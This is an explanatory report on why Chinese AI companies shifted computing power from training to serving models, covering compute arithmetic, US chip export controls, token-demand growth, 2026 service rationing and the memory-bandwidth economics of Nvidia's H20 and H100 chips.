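# The shift of Chinese AI computing power from training to inference

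## Training, inference and the limits on chips sold to China

Artificial intelligence (AI) computing consists mainly of training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. Both need the same specialised chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which of those chips Chinese companies may buy, while use of Chinese models has grown fast. A common account is that the restrictions and the growth in use pushed the large Chinese cloud and internet companies, chiefly Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to give more of their capacity to serving existing models, which would leave less for training new ones.

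No company publishes a full split of its computing power between training and inference. The evidence comes from company disclosures, press reports based on unnamed sources, and outside estimates. Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* relayed an April 2025 story by the news outlet Caijing about chip sales between the three rivals. Caijing cited people familiar with the matter, and ByteDance called the story untrue.

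### How the two jobs work, and what they cost

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. To predict the next token, the chips multiply numbers that represent the text so far by the model's parameters, layer after layer, and end with a probability for every possible next token. Engineers call this the forward pass. During inference, the software only has to pick a token, append it to the text and run the forward pass again.

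Training uses the model's predictions to adjust its parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the training text already contains the correct next token. The software compares the prediction with that token, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating these answers, known as rollouts, is inference done for training, so the two kinds of work overlap.

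The unit for counting all this is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. (The online guide *How to Scale Your Model* keeps FLOPs, an amount of work, apart from FLOPs per second, a speed. Many sources use the same abbreviation for both.) In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass needs two calculations of that size. One finds how the error changes with the parameters, and the other finds how it changes with the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own adjustment. That makes 4 more, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives, and 6 in total. With N for the number of parameters, the two rules are:

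- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × the number of training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × N for every token served

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair and counts both input and output tokens as served.

N needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, which include many current models. These have a shared part and many "experts", blocks of parameters of which only a few are used for any one token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, replaces the full parameter count with the number used for each token, called the active parameters. It also warns that choosing among experts adds overhead that the simple rule misses.

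A training token therefore takes as much arithmetic as three served tokens, whatever the model's size. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that many tokens will have used as much arithmetic in service as in training once it has served 45 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, that takes about six and a half weeks.

Developers who expect heavy use can reduce total computation by training a smaller model on more data. The usual method for balancing model size against training data, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022 with their Chinchilla model, minimises only training computation. Sardana and colleagues minimised the total for training and inference. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84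 times as much data gives the same predicted quality with 28% less total computation. Expected demand for inference therefore affects what a company trains, as well as how much capacity it has left for training.

The rules are approximate. The fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, has a term that grows with the length of the text, so very long prompts take more than 2N operations per token. More importantly, the rules count operations and don't measure time. EleutherAI, a research group, explains that time can be calculated by dividing the number of operations by the speed the chips actually reach, which is always below the advertised peak. Chips usually fall much further below that peak when serving a model than when training one, so the three-to-one ratio of operations is not a ratio of chips or hours.

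Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from the American company Nvidia. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs as the standard hardware for both. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, likewise treats research, training and serving as uses of the same fleets. Epoch AI counts the chips a developer uses separately from the chips it owns, because much of the capacity is rented. A chip that is answering users can't be used for training at the same time, so a company short of chips has to choose between the two.

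"Training" can also refer to more than the run that produces a named model. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that run comes after a long and expensive series of experiments, and R&D compute includes both. A company could cut its experiments and protect its final runs, and outsiders would see little change for a while.

### The companies

Four of the companies are hyperscalers, which run very large data centres for themselves and for cloud customers. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has a big cloud business and develops the Qwen models. In February 2025 it pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, according to the digest of Caixin's *Alibaba Fights Tencent for Dominance Over AI in China* (2025). Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models (now Hy) and runs a chatbot,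 Yuanbao. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops the Doubao models and a chatbot of the same name. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, handled nearly half of all calls to models on China's public clouds in 2024, according to Caixin. Baidu, the search company, develops the Ernie models and designs its own AI chips.

The other four are smaller and mostly known for their models. DeepSeek became famous worldwide in early 2025 with R1, which Tencent soon built into Yuanbao. Moonshot makes the Kimi series. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI ranked Kimi K2.6 as the most capable model on its index at the time among open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and MiniMax both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They are unusually well documented because, as Epoch AI found, they disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their listing documents.

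These groups overlap. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, and Alibaba's cloud arm offered MiniMax computing resources along with cash. Some of a hyperscaler's chips may therefore be training another company's model, so it is harder to infer the hyperscaler's own split between training and inference from the number of chips it has.

### US chip controls to mid-2026

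The American rules rely on total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which was the first threshold.

- August to October 2022: the US government imposed licence requirements on the A100 and H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, in August, as a quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026) recounts. The general rule came on 7 October, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It covered chips that both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic but had slower links.
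- October 2023: a second rule ended that workaround. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that the speed of the links would no longer count and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences too. So did sales of controlled chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, with far less arithmetic but fast memory.
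- 2024: the controls reached high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, which also restricted what Chinese chipmakers could buy for their own designs.
- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any chip matching its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The stated reason, in the notice that Nvidia (2025) gave investors, was the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In its results for the quarter Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.
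- August 2025: Washington began to grant H20 licences, but the Chinese government restricted the sales and Nvidia could not sell its stock.
- January and February 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened the much stronger H200 to case-by-case review, with conditions that included independent testing in the United States. Licences for small amounts followed in February. Beijing restricted these sales as well, and in the quarter to July they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

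The outgoing Biden administration published another rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025. It hardly matters here because the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip available in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export to China. Under the export controls in force before the H200 decision, the US chip had 23.6 times the processing performance. Allowing the H200 reduced the ratio to 3.54. These ratios cover only peak arithmetic performance per chip and leave out memory, which matters a great deal for serving. They also apply in practice only if licensed chips reach China.

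Most of the chips did not reach China. Washington granted licences for the H20 and then the H200, but both times Beijing held back the imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes this to China's wish to depend less on American technology, even while its own companies needed more computing power. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Since August 2025, the shortage has therefore been partly the Chinese government's choice, not only the result of American restrictions.

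The American rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted computing performance and, for a year, the links between chips, which are the properties that large training runs need most. The United States did not limit memory bandwidth on finished AI chips, which largely determines how fast a model can write its answers, until the H20 requirement of April 2025. For about eighteen months before that, Chinese companies could buy a chip better suited to inference than to training, even if they would have preferred a different one.

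### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on Chinese AI often conflate three claims: that inference takes a larger share of computing power, that training has shrunk in absolute terms, and that computing capacity inside China serves users while training happens abroad. Any one of these can be true without the others, so the following sections test each separately.

Inference can take a larger share of computing power while training also grows. A hypothetical company might have 100 units of computing power, with 60 for training and 40 for inference. If two years later it has 200 units and uses 80 for training and 120 for inference, the inference share has risen from 40% to 60%, but training has also grown by a third. Showing that training shrank therefore requires both the total computing power and the split at two dates. According to Caixin's digest, Tencent paused training of Hunyuan in February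 2025 to support its use of DeepSeek's model. This is good evidence that inference can displace training under short-term pressure, but weak evidence about the following year.

A rising inference share does not prove a shortage of chips either. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the fact that developers can trade one against the other, since a better-trained model can reach the same performance with less computation per answer. If ten times the training computation cuts inference computation to a tenth, the product of the two is fixed, and their total is smallest when they are equal. If about three times the training is enough for the same saving, the total is smallest when training uses twice as much computation as inference. In either case, a company that trained heavily before it had many users would see its inference share rise as users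 arrived, whether or not it was short of chips.

Evidence for the claim about location has to show where particular training runs took place. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to train abroad, because they could not buy the best chips, even through a foreign subsidiary, but could rent time on chips that someone else owned in a third country. They could do this freely until November 2026, when the US government moved to restrict remote access (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The H200 licences also gave companies a reason to use chips abroad, since most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A company that trained abroad on rented chips could use all its chips in China for inference and still be training more than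 before.

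## How demand for tokens outgrew the supply of chips

In early 2024, language models in China handled roughly 100 billion tokens a day. By March 2026 they handled 140 trillion a day, 1,400 times as many, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). The country's stock of AI chips also grew fast, but far less than 1,400-fold. In the first months of 2026, most of the big Chinese AI companies ran short of capacity to serve their customers and began to limit sales, set quotas or raise prices.

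### Token counts from 2024 to 2026

ByteDance's Doubao models handled 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and more than 180 trillion in June 2026, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* (李, 2026), a report from a company event. Daily use had passed 120 trillion by early April, so it grew by half in less than three months. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, said at the event that use had risen more than tenfold in a year and showed no sign of slowing. *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (证券时报, 2026), a newspaper report on the same event, attributes the growth to coding tools, video generation and agents (programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps).

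| Date | What the count covers | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | All of China | about 100 billion |
| May 2024 | Doubao models | 120 billion |
| March 2026 | All of China | over 140 trillion |
| Early April 2026 | Doubao models | over 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | Doubao models | over 180 trillion |
| June 2026 | All of China | over 500 trillion |
| Early November 2026 | Tencent's WorkBuddy | over 100 trillion |

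The Doubao and WorkBuddy figures are company disclosures, and the national totals come from press reports. The March total is from *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026), and the June total is from *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026).

The national totals are hard to reconcile. If Doubao accounted for 120 of the 140 trillion tokens a day in spring, all other Chinese models shared about 20 trillion. By June, three months later, the same subtraction leaves them 320 trillion, or sixteen times as much. Some of that growth is surely real, but the June count probably also includes kinds of use that the March count missed, so the two are a poor basis for calculating a growth rate. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) relays a full-year forecast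 that averages about 274 trillion a day. At June's rate of 500 trillion a day, the second half of the year alone would come to 92 quadrillion, so the forecast and the June count agree only on the order of magnitude.

Sales of model access through public clouds account for a small part of token demand. According to 证券时报, China's public clouds handled 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025. ByteDance's Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of them, or about 2.6 trillion a day. Going by Tan's statement about tenfold growth, Doubao's total in the middle of that year was probably not far below 18 trillion a day. Most of ByteDance's tokens must therefore have come from outside its public cloud business, presumably from its own apps.

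Tencent's growth came later and faster. WorkBuddy, its agent for office work, had more than 10 million daily users by early November 2026 and used over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 智东西's report on the company's quarterly results, *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, said he believed this made it the largest AI application in China by language-model tokens, as quoted in IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). The figure can't be compared directly with Doubao's, because WorkBuddy is one application and Doubao is a family of models behind many. Dividing tokens by users gives about 10 million tokens per person per day, the length of some 75 novels. Nobody types or reads that much, so nearly all of it must be text that software passes back and forth with the model.

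### Why agents use so many tokens

Asking a question in a chat and getting an answer might take 1,500 tokens in all. An agent given a task such as fixing a bug, by contrast, searches the files, opens some of them, changes a few lines, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. Each step is a separate request to the model. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to send the instructions, the files and everything the agent has done so far, including the results, again with each one.

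The tokens add up quickly. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds 1,000 more. The model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second, and 24,000 at the twentieth, for a total of 290,000, almost 200 times as many as in the chat. Doubling the number of steps to forty more than triples the total, to 980,000.

This simple case agrees with what people in the industry report. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, said that agents such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, need tens to hundreds of times more tokens per task, according to the digest of Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the investment firm Qiming, said more loosely in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) that coding and agents use tokens on a different scale from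 the chat applications of the previous two or three years. Both men benefit if demand looks strong, but the mechanism is real, and American companies encountered it too. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers to its coding service use it through OpenClaw and similar tools. Caixin's digest attributes this to how such programs managed their records, which used so many tokens that Anthropic lost money on them.

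The number of users is therefore no longer a good guide to how many chips a company will need, because an agent with ten million users can need more computing power than a chatbot with a hundred million.

### How fast the supply grew

China's AI computing capacity was 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to industry ministry figures reported by Xinhua. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.) A month later it was 2,450 EFLOPS, according to figures from the electricity industry's association in 财经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), though the association may count slightly differently from the ministry.

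Capacity rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level in the year to June, while Doubao's daily tokens rose more than tenfold. Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent's cloud business for financial firms, said in November that demand was growing three times faster than supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Xie's company sells computing power, so he has reason to call it scarce, but the Doubao and ministry figures also suggest that demand grew faster than supply.

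Neither comparison is exact, because the computation each token requires depends on the model and on how much of the text the servers have already processed. If computation per token fell by two thirds in a year, capacity that grew 2.8 times could serve more than eight times as many tokens. Reductions in computation per token explain much of how companies served so many tokens, and why the shortage was worst when agents spread suddenly, before companies had time to adapt.

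### Rationing in 2024 and again in 2026

Chinese companies had rationed AI services before. In June 2024 the news site The Information reported that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were making heavy corporate users wait in line. Lim (2024), in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, relayed the report and added that Moonshot was warning its chatbot users about a lack of computing power at peak times. Kuaishou, a video platform, had limited the number of people who could test its video generator. ByteDance declined to comment on what it called market rumours, and the other companies did not respond.

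At that time China used perhaps a thousandth of the tokens it would use in 2026. Companies still ran short, because what limits a service is the number of chips set aside for it, not the number its owner has in total. Rationing is therefore good evidence that serving capacity was tight, but we can't tell from rationing alone whether a company had too few chips or had given too many of them to training.

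Z.ai is the best-documented case in the broader shortage of early 2026. In December 2025 its new model GLM-4.7 brought a rush of subscribers to its coding plan, a monthly subscription for programmers. By January they were getting error messages and slow answers at peak hours. From 23 January the company cut new subscriptions to 20% of the previous daily number to improve service for existing users, according to the brokerage LongPort. In the same announcement, Z.ai promised to act against "malicious" use, according to *Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*. On 12 February it raised the price of the plan by at least 30% for new subscribers (Reuters, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, 2026), and in the following weeks it also charged more for direct access to its models. On 13 April it gave refunds to coding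 plan users.

Caixin described the other cases in April:

- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April. Only a premium package remained, and that one often sold out. Alibaba's Qwen unit had already suspended non-essential internal work over the Spring Festival in February to free up computing power.
- ByteDance switched off a Doubao phone feature during the same holiday to save chips and prevent failures. It also set periodic quotas for customers of its cloud.
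- Tencent Cloud and Baidu set periodic quotas too, to hold down high-frequency use.
- DeepSeek's service was down for nearly 12 hours in late March.
- Moonshot and MiniMax had overloaded or suspended their programming interfaces, the connections through which other companies' software uses their models. Moonshot repeatedly restricted access to Kimi.

Most of these details come from an AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with its article, so they may contain small errors. The decisions of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to turn away paying customers are much better evidence of a chip shortage than the price increases or DeepSeek's long outage. A company may raise prices simply because customers will pay more, and a software fault can cause a long outage. But a company that could have served those customers at a profit had no obvious reason to refuse them, especially when every competitor was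 trying to win over programmers.

American export controls were probably not the only cause of the shortage. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, could not keep up with demand. Caixin reported that its next three factories for this generation of chips would not start production until 2027 and 2028. The Chinese companies were competing for chips that were scarce worldwide, and they could not legally buy the best ones.

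### The arithmetic of 100 trillion tokens a day

Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as serving one. Serving 100 trillion tokens a day therefore takes as much arithmetic as training the same model on 33 trillion tokens a day, more than twice the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.

To turn this into operations one needs the size of the model. With 30 billion active parameters, a plausible size for a mixture-of-experts model but an assumption here, the calculation is:

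2 × (30 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP a day

Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. On these assumptions, a service as busy as WorkBuddy would use as much computation in a day as two such training runs.

The real figure is almost certainly much lower, mainly because of caching. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate numbers for every token, which it needs again for each token that follows. The server can store these numbers and reload them if the next request begins with the same text, so the model only has to process what is new. Agents benefit most from this because they keep resending the same record. In the twenty-step example above, 266,000 of the 290,000 tokens (92%) are repeats.

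ByteDance's prices suggest how much caching saves. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million input tokens, but only 1.2 yuan for tokens already in the cache, according to 证券时报. These prices don't show ByteDance's actual costs, and loading cached data still takes memory and time. But an 80% discount would be hard to sustain if cached tokens cost nearly as much to serve as new ones.

Smaller models reduce the computation further. On 16 November 2026 Tencent released Hy4 flash, which has 224 billion parameters, only 12 billion of them active. IT168 reported that it cost a twentieth as much per task as the full Hy4 on Tencent's own set of office tasks. The table shows the daily computation for 100 trillion tokens with and without these savings. Its figures count no computation for cached tokens and rest on the cautious assumption that 80% of all tokens come from the cache.

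| Active parameters | No caching | 80% of tokens cached |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 12 billion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.48 × 10^24 FLOP |

For a model with 30 billion active parameters, 6 × 10^24 FLOP a day is therefore best treated as an upper bound. (Caching also removes much of the extra arithmetic that very long prompts need.) Both savings together cut the total by 92%, but the service would still use as much arithmetic every five or six days as the entire 15-trillion-token training run.

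That is still a lot, but serving doesn't necessarily take most of a company's chips, since experiments may use far more than final training runs. However, the same amount of computation usually occupies more chips in serving than in training, a gap that companies can narrow with better software. Mooncake, a serving system from a team led by the computer scientist Zheng Weimin, uses one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers. This lets the same hardware handle 75% more requests, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026).

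Cheaper tokens attract more use, so the savings may not free chips for training. On its first day in WorkBuddy, Hy4 flash received ten times as many calls as the Hy4 preview had on its own first day. It handled 50 trillion tokens across all services that day.

### Idle data centres and scarce chips

China's data centres have a reputation for being half-empty, which seems inconsistent with a chip shortage. The national totals also suggest spare capacity. Running at full speed all day, the country's 2,185 EFLOPS of capacity could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. Serving 500 trillion tokens without caching, on models with 30 billion active parameters, would take 3 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of that. The industry ministry put the operating rate of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%, so more than a quarter of capacity was apparently not in use.

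China can have vacant data centres and a shortage of computing power at the same time, partly because an empty data centre usually has no AI chips in it. Vacancy here means unsold space and power, which don't help a company that can't get chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. It attributes the high vacancy to operators building too much, and mainly for many small tenants, before AI companies arrived wanting very large sites. It estimates that ByteDance already occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered capacity.

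Some installed chips still sit idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, described a shortage of advanced capacity alongside underused low-end and mid-range capacity, and blamed incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between owners and customers. A model tuned for Nvidia's software will not run well on another maker's chip until engineers adapt it, and the effort may not be worthwhile for a small or old cluster.

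Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". Zheng gave several reasons, Yicai Global reported. Training needs large connected clusters while inference needs small units, so capacity in the wrong form goes unsold. Chips that are overloaded at peak hours are little used at night, and there is no cheaper night rate to attract other work. Data centres in regions with cheap electricity are often far from customers. Zheng also said that a rented chip may do little useful work, so a figure like the ministry's 71.4% can overstate how much chips are really used if it counts those that are merely switched on or rented out.

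China could therefore get considerably more out of the chips it has, but idle capacity does not disprove the shortage. The one-sixth figure calculated above compares average demand with the combined peak speed of every AI chip in the country, including chips that are busy training, chips that run no large model well, and chips that reach only a small part of their peak speed when serving models. Alibaba could have reopened sales of its coding package by renting an underused cluster of older chips in a western province only if its models ran there at an acceptable speed and cost.

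### The shortage in November 2026

Computing power was still short in November. 第一财经 relayed a state television report that AI computing capacity could not catch up with demand in the short term and that companies would have to get more from what they had. Companies had the money to buy more. Everlyn and colleagues noted that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made $20 billion in capital expenditure in the second quarter, more than double the year before. In the third quarter Tencent alone spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and by 智东西's calculation it paid another 86 billion yuan in advance for computing power.

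Tencent's experience that month suggests that serving had become easier to expand than training. When Hy4 arrived in WorkBuddy on 4 November, many users hit their quotas on the first day, and Tencent then expanded capacity tenfold. By contrast, Z.ai's restrictions at the start of the year had lasted for months, though Z.ai is a far smaller company. Two weeks after the Hy4 launch, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the latest limits on imports of advanced chips had reduced the computing power everyone could use, whether rented or owned, and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer as a result. The chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, did not expect the limits to hold back cloud revenue, and said the models in WorkBuddy could run on Chinese-made chips.

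## Why a chip too slow for training can still serve a model

Weaker chips, such as the Chinese-made ones Mitchell mentioned, can still serve a model because serving is often limited by memory bandwidth, while training is limited mainly by arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move per second between its memory and its arithmetic units. Nvidia's H20, a reduced chip made for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth.

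### The roofline model

A chip can't multiply by a parameter until it has fetched that parameter from memory. It fetches and calculates at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains:

time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a job's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. The crossover is the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. A job below that ratio is memory-bound, which means the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data and faster ones would not help. A job above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory. Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of attainable speed against intensity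 slopes upwards and then runs flat at the chip's peak.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Crossover, operations per byte | 37 | 295 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Links to chips in the same server | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum rated power | 400 W | 700 W |

The H20 column follows Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same speeds for the H20s at Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 in its data sheet, but that assumes skipping half the multiplications, which is possible only when enough parameters are zero. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 989 trillion without this shortcut.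 With 8-bit numbers, which many servers use, both chips calculate twice as fast, and the crossovers rise to 74 for the H20 and about 590 for the H100.

The H100's high ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth reflects a long trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. By the time of the H100, a chip had far more arithmetic capacity than a memory-bound job could use. In designing the H20, Nvidia mostly cut capacity that such a job would have left idle.

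### Prefill, decode and training

A server answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, running once for each.

During prefill, the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every token in the prompt. A 16-bit parameter is 2 bytes, and each token needs 2 operations per parameter, so the arithmetic intensity equals the number of tokens in the pass. A 4,000-token prompt gives about 4,000 operations per byte, far above both crossovers. When the model decodes for a single user, each pass handles one token, so the intensity is only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and most of the arithmetic units sit idle. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode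 as in prefill.

Training resembles prefill because the text already exists. The chips can therefore process many thousands of tokens together, in a forward pass and then a backward pass, and reuse each parameter for all of them. Training and prefill are both normally compute-bound, and the H100's peak computing speed is 6.7 times that of the H20 (989 ÷ 148).

Servers reduce the waste in decode by batching, or generating the next token for many users in the same pass, so that the chip fetches the parameters once for the whole batch. For a simple model, the intensity equals the number of requests, so the H20 reaches its crossover at a batch of 37 and the H100 at 295. The figures in the table are for a 30-billion-parameter dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). They assume 16-bit numbers and peak speeds, and count only the parameters.

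| Requests in the batch | H20, tokens/s | H100, tokens/s | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 56 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1,067 | 893 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 2,467 | 2,066 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 2,467 | 2,457 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 2,467 | 7,147 | 0.35 |
| 295 | 2,467 | 16,471 | 0.15 |

In small batches the H20 is about 1.2 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths. Its output stops growing at 37 requests per batch, it loses its lead at 44, and in the largest batches it is nearly seven times slower. Whether the H20 is a good chip for serving therefore depends on how large the batches are in practice.

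### Stored context and mixture-of-experts models

The table leaves out the KV cache (short for "keys and values"), the intermediate numbers that the server keeps for every earlier token. Each request has its own, so batching does not spread the cost of reading it. *RoofLang* (2026) uses a formula that comes down to this:

bytes moved per new token = P ÷ B + K

P is the size of the parameters in bytes, B is the number of requests in the batch, and K is the size of one request's KV cache. A larger batch shrinks the first term but not K.

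KV caches also take up memory, which limits how many requests a chip can process at once. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI developer StepFun, gives a figure of 1.07 GB for one request with 8,000 tokens of context on the dense model Qwen3 32B. The 30-billion-parameter model's parameters take up 60 GB, leaving 20 GB on an H100 and 36 GB on an H20. If each request also needs 1.07 GB on this model, the H100 has room for 18 requests and the H20 for 33. One pass takes about 24 milliseconds on either chip, so the H20 generates almost 1,400 tokens a second and the H100 about 760. But if eight chips share one copy of the parameters, each has room for many more requests, and the H100 is again about 1.5 times as fast.

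How well the H20 serves a model also depends on the model's design. StepFun calculated that, with 8-bit numbers, attention, the part of the model that uses the KV cache, performs 32 operations per byte in the large Qwen3 model and 512 in DeepSeek-V3. The H20's crossover of 74 lies between them. DeepSeek compresses its KV cache, which saves memory but takes extra arithmetic, and the H20 is slow at arithmetic. StepFun assumed rents of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed. At those prices, attention for a million Qwen3 tokens would cost 5.4 cents on the H20 and 13.5 cents on the H800. For DeepSeek-V3, it would cost 12.8 cents on the H20 and 5.4 cents on the H800.

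In StepFun's own timings with 8,000 tokens of context, a Qwen3 attention layer took 812 microseconds on the H20 and 382 on the H800, although in theory the H20 should have been faster. The DeepSeek layer took 1,252 microseconds on the H20 and 372 on the H800. Part of the gap arises because the timings include some other matrix multiplications in a batch of 256, which is well above the H20's crossover. Zhang and colleagues describe another likely cause. Chips of this generation multiply in blocks of 64 rows, so a smaller job wastes part of each block. The H800 has much more computing power to spare, so this waste slows it less.

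Mixture-of-experts models suit the H20 better than dense models do. Different tokens in a batch use different experts, so the chips have to fetch nearly all of them. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates that in a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so each fetched byte gets about 18 times less arithmetic than in a dense model. On a group of H20s, this raises the crossover from 37 requests to about 670, or to roughly 225 once attention over 8,000 tokens is included. By the same rule, the H100's crossover would exceed 5,000 without attention. Liu had not yet tested these limits against measured serving speeds.

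### What else training needs

A company could try to make up for slow chips by using more of them. About 6,700 H20s match the peak arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s. In training, however, all the chips have to stay in sync. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups must combine these changes before the next step. For a 30-billion-parameter model, one full set of changes in 16-bit numbers is 60 GB, and a training run has many thousands of steps. When the model is serving users, a 1,000-token answer is only a few kilobytes of text.

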